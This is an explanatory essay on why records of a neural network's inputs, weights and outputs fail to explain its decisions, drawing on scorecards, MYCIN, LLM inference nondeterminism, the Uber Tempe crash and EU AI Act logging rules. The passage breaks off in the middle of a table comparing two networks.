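# Why logging inputs and parameters does not explain a deep neural network's decisions

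## What does a log of inputs and parameters record, and when is it enough?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by arithmetic, using numbers fitted to example data during training. Lenders, hospitals and public offices use such programs to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Someone who gets an unfavorable decision may want a record of the input, the version of the program that ran, and the output. They may also want an explanation, in terms they can understand, of how that input led to the decision.

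For some automated decisions, a complete record of the inputs and parameters is enough to explain the result. The reasons it works in those cases help to show why such a record fails to explain a deep neural network's decisions, even though a network is only arithmetic and the record contains every number in it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, recording and explaining are separate duties with different start dates. According to Mahale (2026), *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, the Act's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the logging duty for the high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. During the sixteen months between those dates, people can ask for explanations of decisions that the Act does not yet require anyone to log.

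### Units, layers and weights

The smallest part of a network is the unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe what it does in two steps. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, and adds up the results together with one further number, the bias. Then it passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias c, the sum is

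z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

and the unit's output is f(z). This output is the unit's activation.

Their example unit has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The unit then applies an activation function to this sum. The simplest activation function, and perhaps the most common, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Under ReLU, the activation is 0.87. If the sum were −0.87, the activation would be 0.

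Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines a network as a chain of nested functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), with one function per layer. The number of layers is the network's depth, hence the word "deep". All layers except the last are called hidden layers.

The parameters are the weights and biases, though people often call them all "weights". Training sets the parameters, and the model uses the same ones for every applicant until someone retrains or replaces it. It computes new activations for each applicant. A single decision is y = f(x, θ), where x is the input, θ is the full set of parameters and y is the output.

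### What goes into the log

A parameter log is a stored record of x, θ and y for one decision, plus whatever else an engineer would need in order to run the calculation again. In full it holds:

- the input, in the form in which it reached the network;
- the model version;
- the weights and biases, or a pointer to a stored copy of them;
- the settings, such as the cut-off at which the lender refuses;
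- the random seed, which is the number that starts off the program's random draws, if it makes any;
- the output;
- the time.

Real logs tend to record less than a full log of inputs and parameters. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current practice concentrates on inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions, errors and calls to outside tools. A version number can stand in for the weights if somebody has kept the weights it refers to, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) accordingly lists version-control records and the lineage of models and datasets alongside the operational logs. *Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, but it prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Those are the times of use, the database searched, the input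 that produced a match, and the people who verified the result, but not the weights. A log of inputs and parameters therefore holds more than anyone is likely to keep, which makes it a fair test of how much records can explain.

Leaving the random seed out of a log can ruin a later investigation. Mahale shows this on an artificial four-step process in which a retrieval step decides the outcome, a later step usually carries out what the retrieval found, and the other two steps have no connection to the outcome. To measure a step's effect, Mahale redraws that step's action and reruns everything after it with the same random draws as in the original run. The unconnected steps always show an effect of exactly zero. The retrieval step also shows exactly zero on about one run in ten, because its two routes to the outcome cancel, even though its direct effect on those runs is 0.25. Without the original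 random draws, an investigator cannot tell whether a zero means that the step is unconnected to the outcome or that its effects cancelled.

### When the record does explain

Take a lender that uses a points scorecard. It adds 3 points for each missed payment, 2 for a new address and 1 for a new job, and it refuses anyone who reaches 5. An applicant with one missed payment, a new address and the same old job scores

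3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5

and the lender refuses. The log contains the inputs (1, 1, 0), the parameters (3, 2, 1), the cut-off and the result. Anybody who can add can get the reasons out of it. The missed payment accounts for three of the five points, the new address for two, the job for none. It is just as easy to see that without the move the score would have been 3 and the loan approved.

This works because the score is a plain sum. A new address subtracts two points for every applicant, whatever else is on the form, so the logged term is that input's contribution to the score. It also helps that there are only three terms and that "missed payment" is meaningful on its own.

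All of this is true even though the scorecard has weights. It is a very small neural network: a single unit with weights 3, 2 and 1 and a bias of −4, which outputs 1 whenever the sum is above zero. (Points are whole numbers, so "above 4" and "at least 5" are the same.) Jurafsky and Martin call such a unit a perceptron. Similar models are also used in practice. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models by logistic regression, which converts the same sort of weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and that FICO chose it partly for interpretability. The inputs included the applicant's debt ratio and number of late payments.

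A log can also be enough when a program uses rules instead of points. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, advised physicians on infections by applying several hundred rules from experts. Under one of them, Rule 009, an organism that is gram-negative and round is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how the program built a "history tree" during each consultation. The tree had a node for every goal the program pursued, and it recorded whether each rule the program tried had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed.

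A physician could question this record during a consultation. When MYCIN asked whether an infection began in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply: the organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and if the patient had not caught it in hospital, there was strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. Typing HOW showed the grounds for any of those earlier findings. For the gram stain, the answer was "You said so", with the number of the question. MYCIN could explain a decision by printing its rules in English because they were already written in terms that physicians use.

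In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules and being surprised at how little its explanations helped them. One rule says not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The trace can show that this rule applied, but not that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens permanent teeth, because nobody had put that into the program. Sometimes there was no medical reason for what MYCIN did. It might consider one hypothesis before another merely because somebody had typed in the rules in that order. Similarly, the scorecard's log shows that the applicant lost two points for a new address, but not why an address should be worth two points, or any.

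So even a good record explains a decision only if we take the rules as given, and it doesn't justify those rules. The record is still very useful, because an applicant who knows that the new address changed the decision can point out that she never moved.

### A network with two inputs

Now suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a network that has two yes/no inputs: a = 1 if the applicant has a new address, and b = 1 if the applicant has a new job. There are two hidden units,

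h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. The lender refuses when y = 1. All four weights from the inputs to the hidden units are 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and −2. Jurafsky and Martin use this very network, minus the loans, as their example of something that no single unit can compute.

| New address (a) | New job (b) | h₁ | h₂ | y | Decision |
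|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | approve |

The lender turns down people with exactly one of the two changes and accepts people with both or neither. The network contains no story behind this pattern, though a person could invent one (perhaps people who change both have moved for a better job).

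An applicant with a new address and an old job applies, and the lender refuses. The log looks like this:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Input | a = 1, b = 0 |
| Model version | 1 |
| Weights into h₁ and h₂ | 1, 1 and 1, 1 |
| Hidden biases | 0 and −1 |
| Output weights | 1 and −2 |
| Settings | refuse if y = 1 |
| Random seed | none |
| Output | y = 1 |
| Time | date and time of the decision |

Someone used to scorecards would probably conclude from the log that the job contributed nothing, because its input is 0. The address input is 1 and its weights are positive, so they would probably also conclude that the lender refused because of the new address, and that a new address counts against an applicant.

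The next applicant has a new job as well as a new address, and gets the loan. On the scorecard, a further change could only add points, but here it turns a refusal into an approval. The log of the refused applicant was complete and correct, yet the natural reading of it gave a false idea of how the lender treats new addresses.

Because the network is tiny, a careful reader can find the pattern by putting the other three combinations through the formula and filling in the table above. The log contains only one row of that table, so she has to compute the other three decisions herself, for people who never applied. This takes a minute with two yes/no inputs, but with thirty there are more than a billion combinations.

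### Following the sums and understanding the parts

Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. The scorecard is both. The lender's network is at least simulatable, because its arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

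It is less clear whether the network is decomposable. With some thought, one can interpret the hidden units: h₁ counts the changes, and h₂ is 1 only when both are present. The network therefore counts the changes and subtracts two if it finds both. This is a good description, but a person worked it out by studying the function, and it appears nowhere in the log. The weight of −2 also doesn't apply to any single item on the application form, whereas the scorecard's 2 applies to a new address. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's categories, defines decomposability more strictly, requiring that the components can be analysed independently. The lender's network fails that standard because nobody can say what effect a new address has without asking about the job.

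The example is also easier to follow than a real case, because Jurafsky and Martin chose its weights by hand to make the sums come out neatly. In practice, training sets the weights.

A large network also has too many weights for a person to simulate it by hand. At one multiplication a second, without stopping, a person would need eleven and a half days to work through a network with a million weights, and about thirty-two years for one with a billion. Lipton notes that this problem is not specific to neural networks. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. Even when each weight has a clear meaning, a person can misinterpret it. In a linear model of flu risk, Lipton observes, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or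 a weak immune system. Someone reading that weight would learn how vaccination affects the model's sum, but could easily draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

### Explanations from an audit trail

The best case for records comes from attempts to build explanations from them. For *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (2020), Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues worked for three months with the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, on a demonstration loan system. In it, an imaginary company uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a borrower will default. The system automatically rejects applications above 50%, approves those at 20% or below, and sends the rest to a simulated loan officer.

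The system records the *provenance* of each decision, a linked account of the data, the processing steps and the people or machines responsible. In application 48, for example, a plant operator with an income of 90,000 asked for 35,000 over 60 months to consolidate debts. The record shows where the credit history and credit score came from and how the system turned the form into inputs for the model (the income went in as its logarithm, 4.954). It also lists the computer, its operating system, its version of Python and the model's running time of six milliseconds. The model estimated 0.354 and recommended approval. Because the estimate was in the middle band, the application went to officer 112, who rejected it.

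Huynh and colleagues say this record is unsuitable to give to an applicant as it stands, because it has too many details that a user may find irrelevant or tedious. Their software instead runs a query that extracts the part relevant to a given question and inserts it into a prepared sentence. They had drawn up thirteen types of question with the regulator. The demonstration answers eight, including whether a human took part in the decision, what types of data the system used, where the data came from, how recent they were, and who was responsible for what. They left out the questions about fairness and bias because there were no agreed definitions, and two others because they needed records of meetings and procedures outside the system.

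For many complaints, these answers will be the ones that matter. If the income had been wrongly entered as 9,000, the applicant could spot the error and object without knowing anything about the model. In a follow-up on credit cards and school places, *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) argue that knowing which item of data drove a model's recommendation is unlikely, by itself, to help a layperson understand how the decision was made. They think much of what goes wrong happens before or after the model runs. They have a point, but it doesn't help an applicant whose data are all correct and who wants to know why those data led to a refusal.

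The audit trail does not help answer that question. Huynh and colleagues write that the model "remains a black-box". The trail records the step in which the model ran, with its input data and its output of 0.354. For application 48, it records that a program recommended approval and an officer rejected the application, with a time and a name for each, but it records no reason for the recommendation or the rejection.

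Even the list of data used shows only that the system passed each item to the model, not whether the item made any difference. Huynh and colleagues call this "syntactic usage". The model received the applicant's debt-to-income figure of 10.55, which may have raised the estimate, lowered it, or had no effect. To find out, they suggest calculating the marginal contribution of each input, which requires running the model on applications that nobody submitted.

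## What can a log establish about a deep network's decision?

The log misled the refused applicant about new addresses, but she or an auditor could still use it to check other suspicions, such as that a clerk overruled the network, that somebody mistyped her form, or that the lender had already moved to version 2. The log records which version ran, on which inputs and when. They can also replay the decision, which means running it again from its record to see whether the output is the same. Version 1 outputs y = 1 for a = 1, b = 0, so if the lender's file gave the output as 0, the file would contain an error.

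### Checking that everyone got the same rule

With the logs for all applicants, an auditor can replay every decision and check that the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) call this procedural regularity in *Accountable Algorithms*. A person facing an automated decision should be able to know that she went through the same procedure as everyone else, and that nobody designed it to disadvantage her in particular.

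A log that the lender keeps for itself is weak evidence of which weights produced a decision. After a complaint, the lender could train new weights that produce the same refusal and file them as version 1. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments to prevent this. Before taking applications, the lender runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. In a dispute, the auditor obtains the weights, recomputes the string and compares it with the published one. If the lender has altered even one digit of one weight, the strings won't match. Kroll and colleagues combine this with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the lender prove that the committed weights produced this output for this applicant without revealing the weights.

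This protects against favoritism and tampering, even when nobody understands the network. Because it works without that understanding, it does not show whether the rule is any good. The two-input network passes because it refuses everyone who has a new address and an old job.

An auditor needs some information that the network does not contain. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) take English administrative law as their model because it treats a decision as a process that starts well before the decision is made. They want organizations to keep records from the commissioning of a system, through the choice of training data and the testing, to individual decisions and their effects. At the lender, such records might show who chose to ask about addresses and jobs, and whether anybody tested the network on people with both changes before it went live. Cobbe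 and colleagues argue that these facts are often missing because nobody thought to record them, which they call "unwitting opacity". They also warn that an incomplete record can misdirect suspicion, and that too much information can hide the relevant part. For a regulator deciding whether the lender acted lawfully, a well-chosen record of the process may be more useful than an account of the hidden units.

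### When a replay gives a different answer

An auditor can rely on replay only if the same record always gives the same output. The lender's network meets this condition because it adds only small whole numbers. Large networks work with fractions, which computers round, so the order of addition can affect the result.

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which a machine adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The correct total is 1,008. Real chips usually keep more digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller, but a large network does an enormous number of additions.

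*LLM-42* (2026) explains why the order of addition can change between two runs of the same request to a large language model, a network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use its chips efficiently, a service processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. The chip runs small programs called kernels, which choose how to divide up a long sum according to the size of their input. In one batch, a kernel may add the numbers straight through. In another, it may split the sum into pieces, add up each piece on a different part of the chip, and then add the subtotals. In the example above, adding straight through gives 1,000, and splitting after the first number gives 1,010. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) reproduces code in which the batch size determines the number of pieces and therefore which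 data each piece covers.

The small differences then pass from layer to layer. Usually they have no visible effect, but sometimes two candidate tokens have almost equal scores and the differences reverse their order. The model then outputs a different token, and everything it generates afterward depends on that token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested how often a model gives different outputs for the same input. They ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks the highest-scoring token and makes no random choice. According to Mahale, they got 80 different completions. These were identical until the 103rd token. A log of the input, weights and settings would have been the same for all 1,000 runs.

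Given the same batch of requests, the computation gives the same result each time. The result can change because the other people's requests in the batch change, and the user can't see those requests or find them in a log of her own. Many engineers had blamed a different mechanism, in which parts of a chip work at the same time and add their numbers in the order they finish. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the post's statement that a typical run of a language model usually contains "not a single atomic add", the kind of operation whose order depends on which part finishes first.

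In some networks, other people's requests can affect more than the rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and each sub-network can process only a limited number of tokens at once. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the sub-network that handles one user's token can therefore depend on what else is in the batch. A replay of the same input may then use different weights.

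The remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 runs gave the same completion. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% with the Thinking Machines version and an average of 34.35% with LMSYS's own. The widely used serving software vLLM also offers the feature as an option, but its documentation page *batch invariance* describes it as still under development and warns that it may reduce performance.

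The remedy also works only within a fixed setup. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) points out that splitting a model across a different number of chips changes the order of addition again, and that kernels that correct only for batch size don't prevent this. Changing the type of chip or the software version can have the same effect. If everything stays fixed, *DiFR* notes, a logged output can be checked simply by running the model again and seeing whether the results are exactly equal. But many services use several kinds of chip and their own kernels.

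Mahale therefore wants the record to include the chip, the software and kernel versions, the precision of the weights, and whether the kernels were batch-invariant. Without these, an auditor whose replay disagrees with the log can't tell whether the provider used a different model or the chip just added numbers in a different order. If a loan application's score is right at the cut-off, a difference in the last digit could change whether it is approved. A replay that matches the log shows that the record is accurate, but not why the model gave that score.

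### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and Uber gave it a comprehensive set of data from the trip.

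Some of these data contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that moments before the crash she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the driving system's status. According to the tablet's data, she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. The camera facing her showed that about six seconds before impact she looked down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone, and that she looked up again about one second before impact. Phone records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's inadequate safety procedures had contributed.

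The car's log also recorded how the driving system classified the woman and where it predicted she would go. The first classification came from radar and the rest came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
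| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; emergency |

The system had detected her in good time, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross in front of the car. The log, together with Uber's description of the software, shows why the prediction failed. The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its past positions, but it discarded the past positions whenever the classification changed. Each time it reclassified the woman, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. If a classification lasted a little longer, the software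 assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue along it. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only if the classification stayed the same.

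The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms and sudden, unnecessary maneuvers. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. It no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian 0.2 seconds later at 39 mph.

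People had written all these rules, so other people could read them, find what was wrong and change it. That is about the most anyone can hope to get from a log. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber's changes. The new software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, no longer waited a second before braking, and would brake even if it could only make the crash less severe.

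But the log doesn't explain why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again. The NTSB's reason is that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalking. That explains the missing prediction, but it doesn't seem to explain the classifications, because the NTSB also says the system could identify pedestrians who were not at a crosswalk. In its analysis, the NTSB says instead that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system, which is true but would apply to any mistake such a system might make.

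The NTSB's technical report describes which sensors fed the classification and how the software gave priority to the most recent observations, but not how the software classified a particular set of laser readings as "bicycle". The NTSB calls the technology machine learning, which may not mean a neural network, but any classifier with learned parameters presents the same problem. With the weights and the raw sensor data, investigators could have replayed the moment 2.6 seconds before impact and perhaps obtained "bicycle" again, but they would still have had to find out what in the readings produced that result.

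Uber did simulate the crash with the recorded sensor data, but it used its newer software from September 2018. It reported that this version would have correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, though it comes from the company responsible. It is much weaker evidence about why the old software failed, because it tested the changes listed above "as well as other changes" all at once.

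### What the AI Act requires of a log

The Tempe investigators had a rich record because Uber was still developing the system and had its own reasons to collect data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to build logging in. Article 12 requires the logs to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may lead to a substantial modification of it;
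- post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows how the system performs after its release;
- monitoring by the deployer, which is the organization that uses the system.

These purposes are sensible, but they all concern the system as a whole. Mahale checked the other articles they refer to and found that none requires a record of what the components did in a particular decision. A provider could satisfy all three purposes and still be unable to say which part of its system led to a refusal.

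The minimum log contents in Article 12 don't apply to credit scoring, which comes under point 5(b) of Annex III, so the provider of a credit system can decide how detailed its logs should be. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write a technical standard on record keeping, but its request specifies only that the standard must cover all the elements referred to in Article 12. As Mahale observes, the Act leaves the details to the standard, and the request for the standard refers back to the Act. A draft standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August 2026 and may be more specific.

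Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The provider must keep the technical documentation, which describes how the system works in general, for ten years. If an employer uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants, someone who challenges her rejection after a year may find that the description of the system is still available but the record of her own case is gone, unless another law requires the logs to be kept longer. Banks must keep their logs under the existing rules for financial records, which were not written to capture the causes of a network's output.

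Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, of 8 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The reasons listed in its preamble are the late arrival of standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement also covers Article 21(2), which lets an authority demand access to the logs.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 and the duties in Article 73(6) have both applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled. Article 73(6) requires a provider to investigate after a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. So until December 2027, the Act requires a provider to look for the causes of an incident but does not require it to have logged anything.

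### Systems that act in several steps

More and more decisions come from agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of model calls, searches and calls to other software. A lending agent might retrieve an applicant's credit file, look up her address, use a language model to assess the application, then enter a refusal in the lender's database. If the refusal is wrong, somebody has to find out which step caused the error. Mahale describes, in four cumulative levels, what the record would have to contain.

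| Level | What the record makes possible | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | monitoring the system as a whole | the Act's technical documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses |
| L1 | putting the steps of one decision in order | an identifier, position and type for each step; its inputs and outputs; the rule that turned the steps into a decision |
| L2 | rerunning the decision with one step changed | the random draws and the probabilities behind them; the chips and software; which tools are safe to run again; the outside data as they were at the time |
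| L3 | an attribution that can withstand a challenge | storage for as long as the technical documentation; someone answerable for the whole record; the effects with their signs, and how often a measure was undefined |

Mahale thinks most monitoring tools already reach L1. An L1 record of the lending agent would show that it retrieved the credit file, then looked up the address, then called the model. But the order of events is poor evidence of what caused the result. The address lookup came before the refusal but may not have affected it.

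To find out how a step affects the outcome, an investigator has to change it and see what happens, which is easy to do wrongly, as Mahale's artificial four-step process shows. The second step is a retrieval, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The fourth step copies the retrieval's value nine times out of ten and otherwise takes the opposite value. The outcome is the average of these two values. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

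Suppose the investigator redraws the retrieval and lets the later steps make new random draws. The outcome now averages 0.5, so the retrieval appears to have an effect of −0.5. She then redraws the first step, one of the two unconnected ones, in the same way. Every later step runs again, including the retrieval, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The outcome again averages 0.5, so the first step also appears to have an effect of −0.5, although it has none. If she instead reuses the original random draws for the later steps, the first step's effect comes out as zero and the retrieval's remains −0.5. L2 therefore requires a record of the random draws. Mahale points out that building in this record from the start takes no extra effort, but nobody can add it afterwards.

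The other L2 requirements are just as practical. An investigator must not rerun a step that sends a letter or moves money, so the record has to identify such steps. If the credit file has changed since the decision, rerunning the retrieval tests the system on different facts. Storing the probabilities from which the model drew each token is the most expensive requirement, and Mahale expects providers to resist it. Without those probabilities, the estimates are still possible but less precise.

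Even an L2 record may not single out one step as the cause. Mahale compared two rules for identifying the responsible step over 60 runs of the artificial process. One, from earlier work by Jaineet Shah, selects the last step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which was the fourth step in every run. Mahale's rule selects the step with the largest effect when the random draws stay the same, which was the retrieval in 52 of the 60 runs. Both choices are reasonable, because the outcome became inevitable at the fourth step but the retrieval usually affected it most. An applicant who receives only the name of a step can't tell in which of these senses the lender means it was responsible.

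The levels are a proposal, and no provider has tried to meet them. Mahale tested the methods on artificial processes and planned an experiment on a live regulated system, but did not have access to one. A record that meets the requirements makes it possible to attribute a decision to a step, but does not establish whether the attribution is accurate.

Steps that involve no chance are also difficult to assess by redrawing their outputs. If one step of the lending agent were the two-input network, redrawing its output for a = 1, b = 0 would give a refusal every time. Its measured effect would be zero, even if that refusal decided the case. Mahale warns that such a zero is "the absence of a measurement" and not evidence that the step had no influence. An investigator could instead force the step to output an approval, which would show whether the refusal mattered to the final decision. To find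 out why the network refused, she would have to look inside the step, where the record consists of the input, the weights and the output.

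## Why do learned weights not state reasons?

In the lender's network, somebody chose the outgoing weight of −2 because it cancels the count of 2 for an applicant with both changes. In a trained network, nobody picks the weights. An engineer writes a program that searches for weights that work, and stops the search when they work well enough.

### How training arrives at a weight

Training usually starts from random weights and a set of examples, each paired with the output the network should produce. For the lender, the examples might be past borrowers and whether they defaulted. The engineer also supplies a loss function, which expresses how wrong the network is on an example as a single number. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly higher or lower, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over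 many examples.

Suppose the lender's other weights are already in place and the last one is at −1.5. A past borrower with both changes repaid her loan, so the output for her should be 0. Her activations are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and the network gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With squared error as the loss, the loss is 0.25 and increases with the weight at a rate of 1 per unit (2 × 0.5 × 1). With a step size of 0.1, the program therefore lowers the weight to −1.6, which reduces the output to 0.4 and the loss to 0.16. The next pass gives −1.68, and each pass closes a fifth of the remaining distance to −2.

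The program never uses the meaning of a or b, or any reason for lending to people who have changed both. If the columns were labeled "left-handed" and "owns a dog" but held the same numbers, it would produce the same weights. In real training, all the weights change at once, and each step depends on the current values of the others, so a weight's final value makes sense only in combination with the rest. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) points out that the loss function's code influences the learning but is not part of the finished product.

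Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that a program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Engineers understand those lines well enough to teach them to students, so they understand the training much better than its result. But the training program is a poor explanation for why a particular applicant was refused a loan, because the same explanation applies to every applicant, including those who were approved.

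### Tracing code to a requirement

Engineers who write safety-critical software by hand must be able to say what each part is for. Under the aircraft and road vehicle standards that Aravantinos and Diehl discuss, they do this with traces. Each requirement has an identifier, such as REQ_123, which the programmer writes in a comment above the function that fulfills the requirement. If a requirement is too vague to program from, engineers first break it down into low-level requirements, which are precise enough to code from without further information.

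Tracing code to a requirement makes somebody think about why the code is there, though it doesn't prove that the code is right. When a programmer can't find a requirement for a piece of code, the code may be unnecessary, or it may do something nobody wanted. Uber's one-second braking delay was a bad rule, but it had a purpose that people could identify and argue about.

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that nobody can trace weights to low-level requirements, because people use networks for problems they can't break down that way. If engineers could break "recognize pedestrians" down into such requirements, they could program each one by hand. In computer vision, this approach failed for decades. Training software could link each weight to the examples that influenced it most, but a reviewer who looked at those examples still wouldn't know what the weight was for.

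Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing other things instead. Each training example would point to an entry in a written model of the situations the system has to handle, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each version of the network would point to the previous version, with a score showing that it did better. The lender's file might then show that version 2 made fewer errors than version 1, which is a reason to use version 2 but not to refuse any particular applicant. Aravantinos and Diehl also admit that developers could cheat by claiming that their last attempt was their first.

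SAFECOMP 2019, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the reviews as an appendix. One reviewer objected that the model of situations gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. That is a fair criticism of the substitutes, but none of the three reviewers disputed that the weights are hard to trace.

### Different weights, same decisions

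The lender can change its network's weights without affecting any decision. If weights stated reasons, changing the weights should change the reasons too.

One way is to swap the two hidden units, along with all their weights. Another is to multiply the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. Its activation is then ten times as large, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), but the smaller outgoing weight keeps its contribution to the output the same.

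| Version | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | weights 1, 1; bias 0; outgoing 1 | weights 1, 1; bias −1; outgoing −2 |
| Swapped | weights 1, 1; bias −1; outgoing −2 | weights 1, 1; bias 0; outgoing 1 |
| Rescaled | weights 1, 1; bias 0; outgoing 1 | weights 10, 10; bias −10; outgoing −0.2 |

All three versions compute the same output for every possible input, including fractions, yet their logs differ, and so would the published hashes of their weights. On the scorecard, multiplying the points for a new address by ten would mean refusing everyone who had moved. In the network, the change from −2 to −0.2 offsets the change from 1 to 10, so the change from 1 to 10 can't be interpreted on its own.

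*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) finds that a layer of d hidden units can be reordered in d! ways (d × (d − 1) × … × 1) and rescaled by d freely chosen factors without changing the network's output. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, each with infinitely many scalings. Reordering preserves the output with any activation function, but rescaling changes it with some, such as the S-shaped sigmoid.

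These changes are fairly harmless, because a careful reader could undo them by choosing a standard order and scale before comparing two logs. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports a proof by Rolnick and Kording that, under certain conditions, reordering and rescaling are the only such changes possible, and that someone can reconstruct a network's weights from its behavior, apart from their order and scale. The paper adds that nobody knows in general when other, hidden symmetries exist.

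### A second network with a different story

A more serious problem arises when two networks make the same decisions by different routes. Suppose another lender uses

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

and also refuses when y = 1. Its first hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and −1, its second has −1 and 1, both biases are 0, and both outgoing weights are 1.

| New address (a) | New job (b) | First network: h₁, h₂ | Second network: ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) | Decision by both |
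|---|---|---|---|---|
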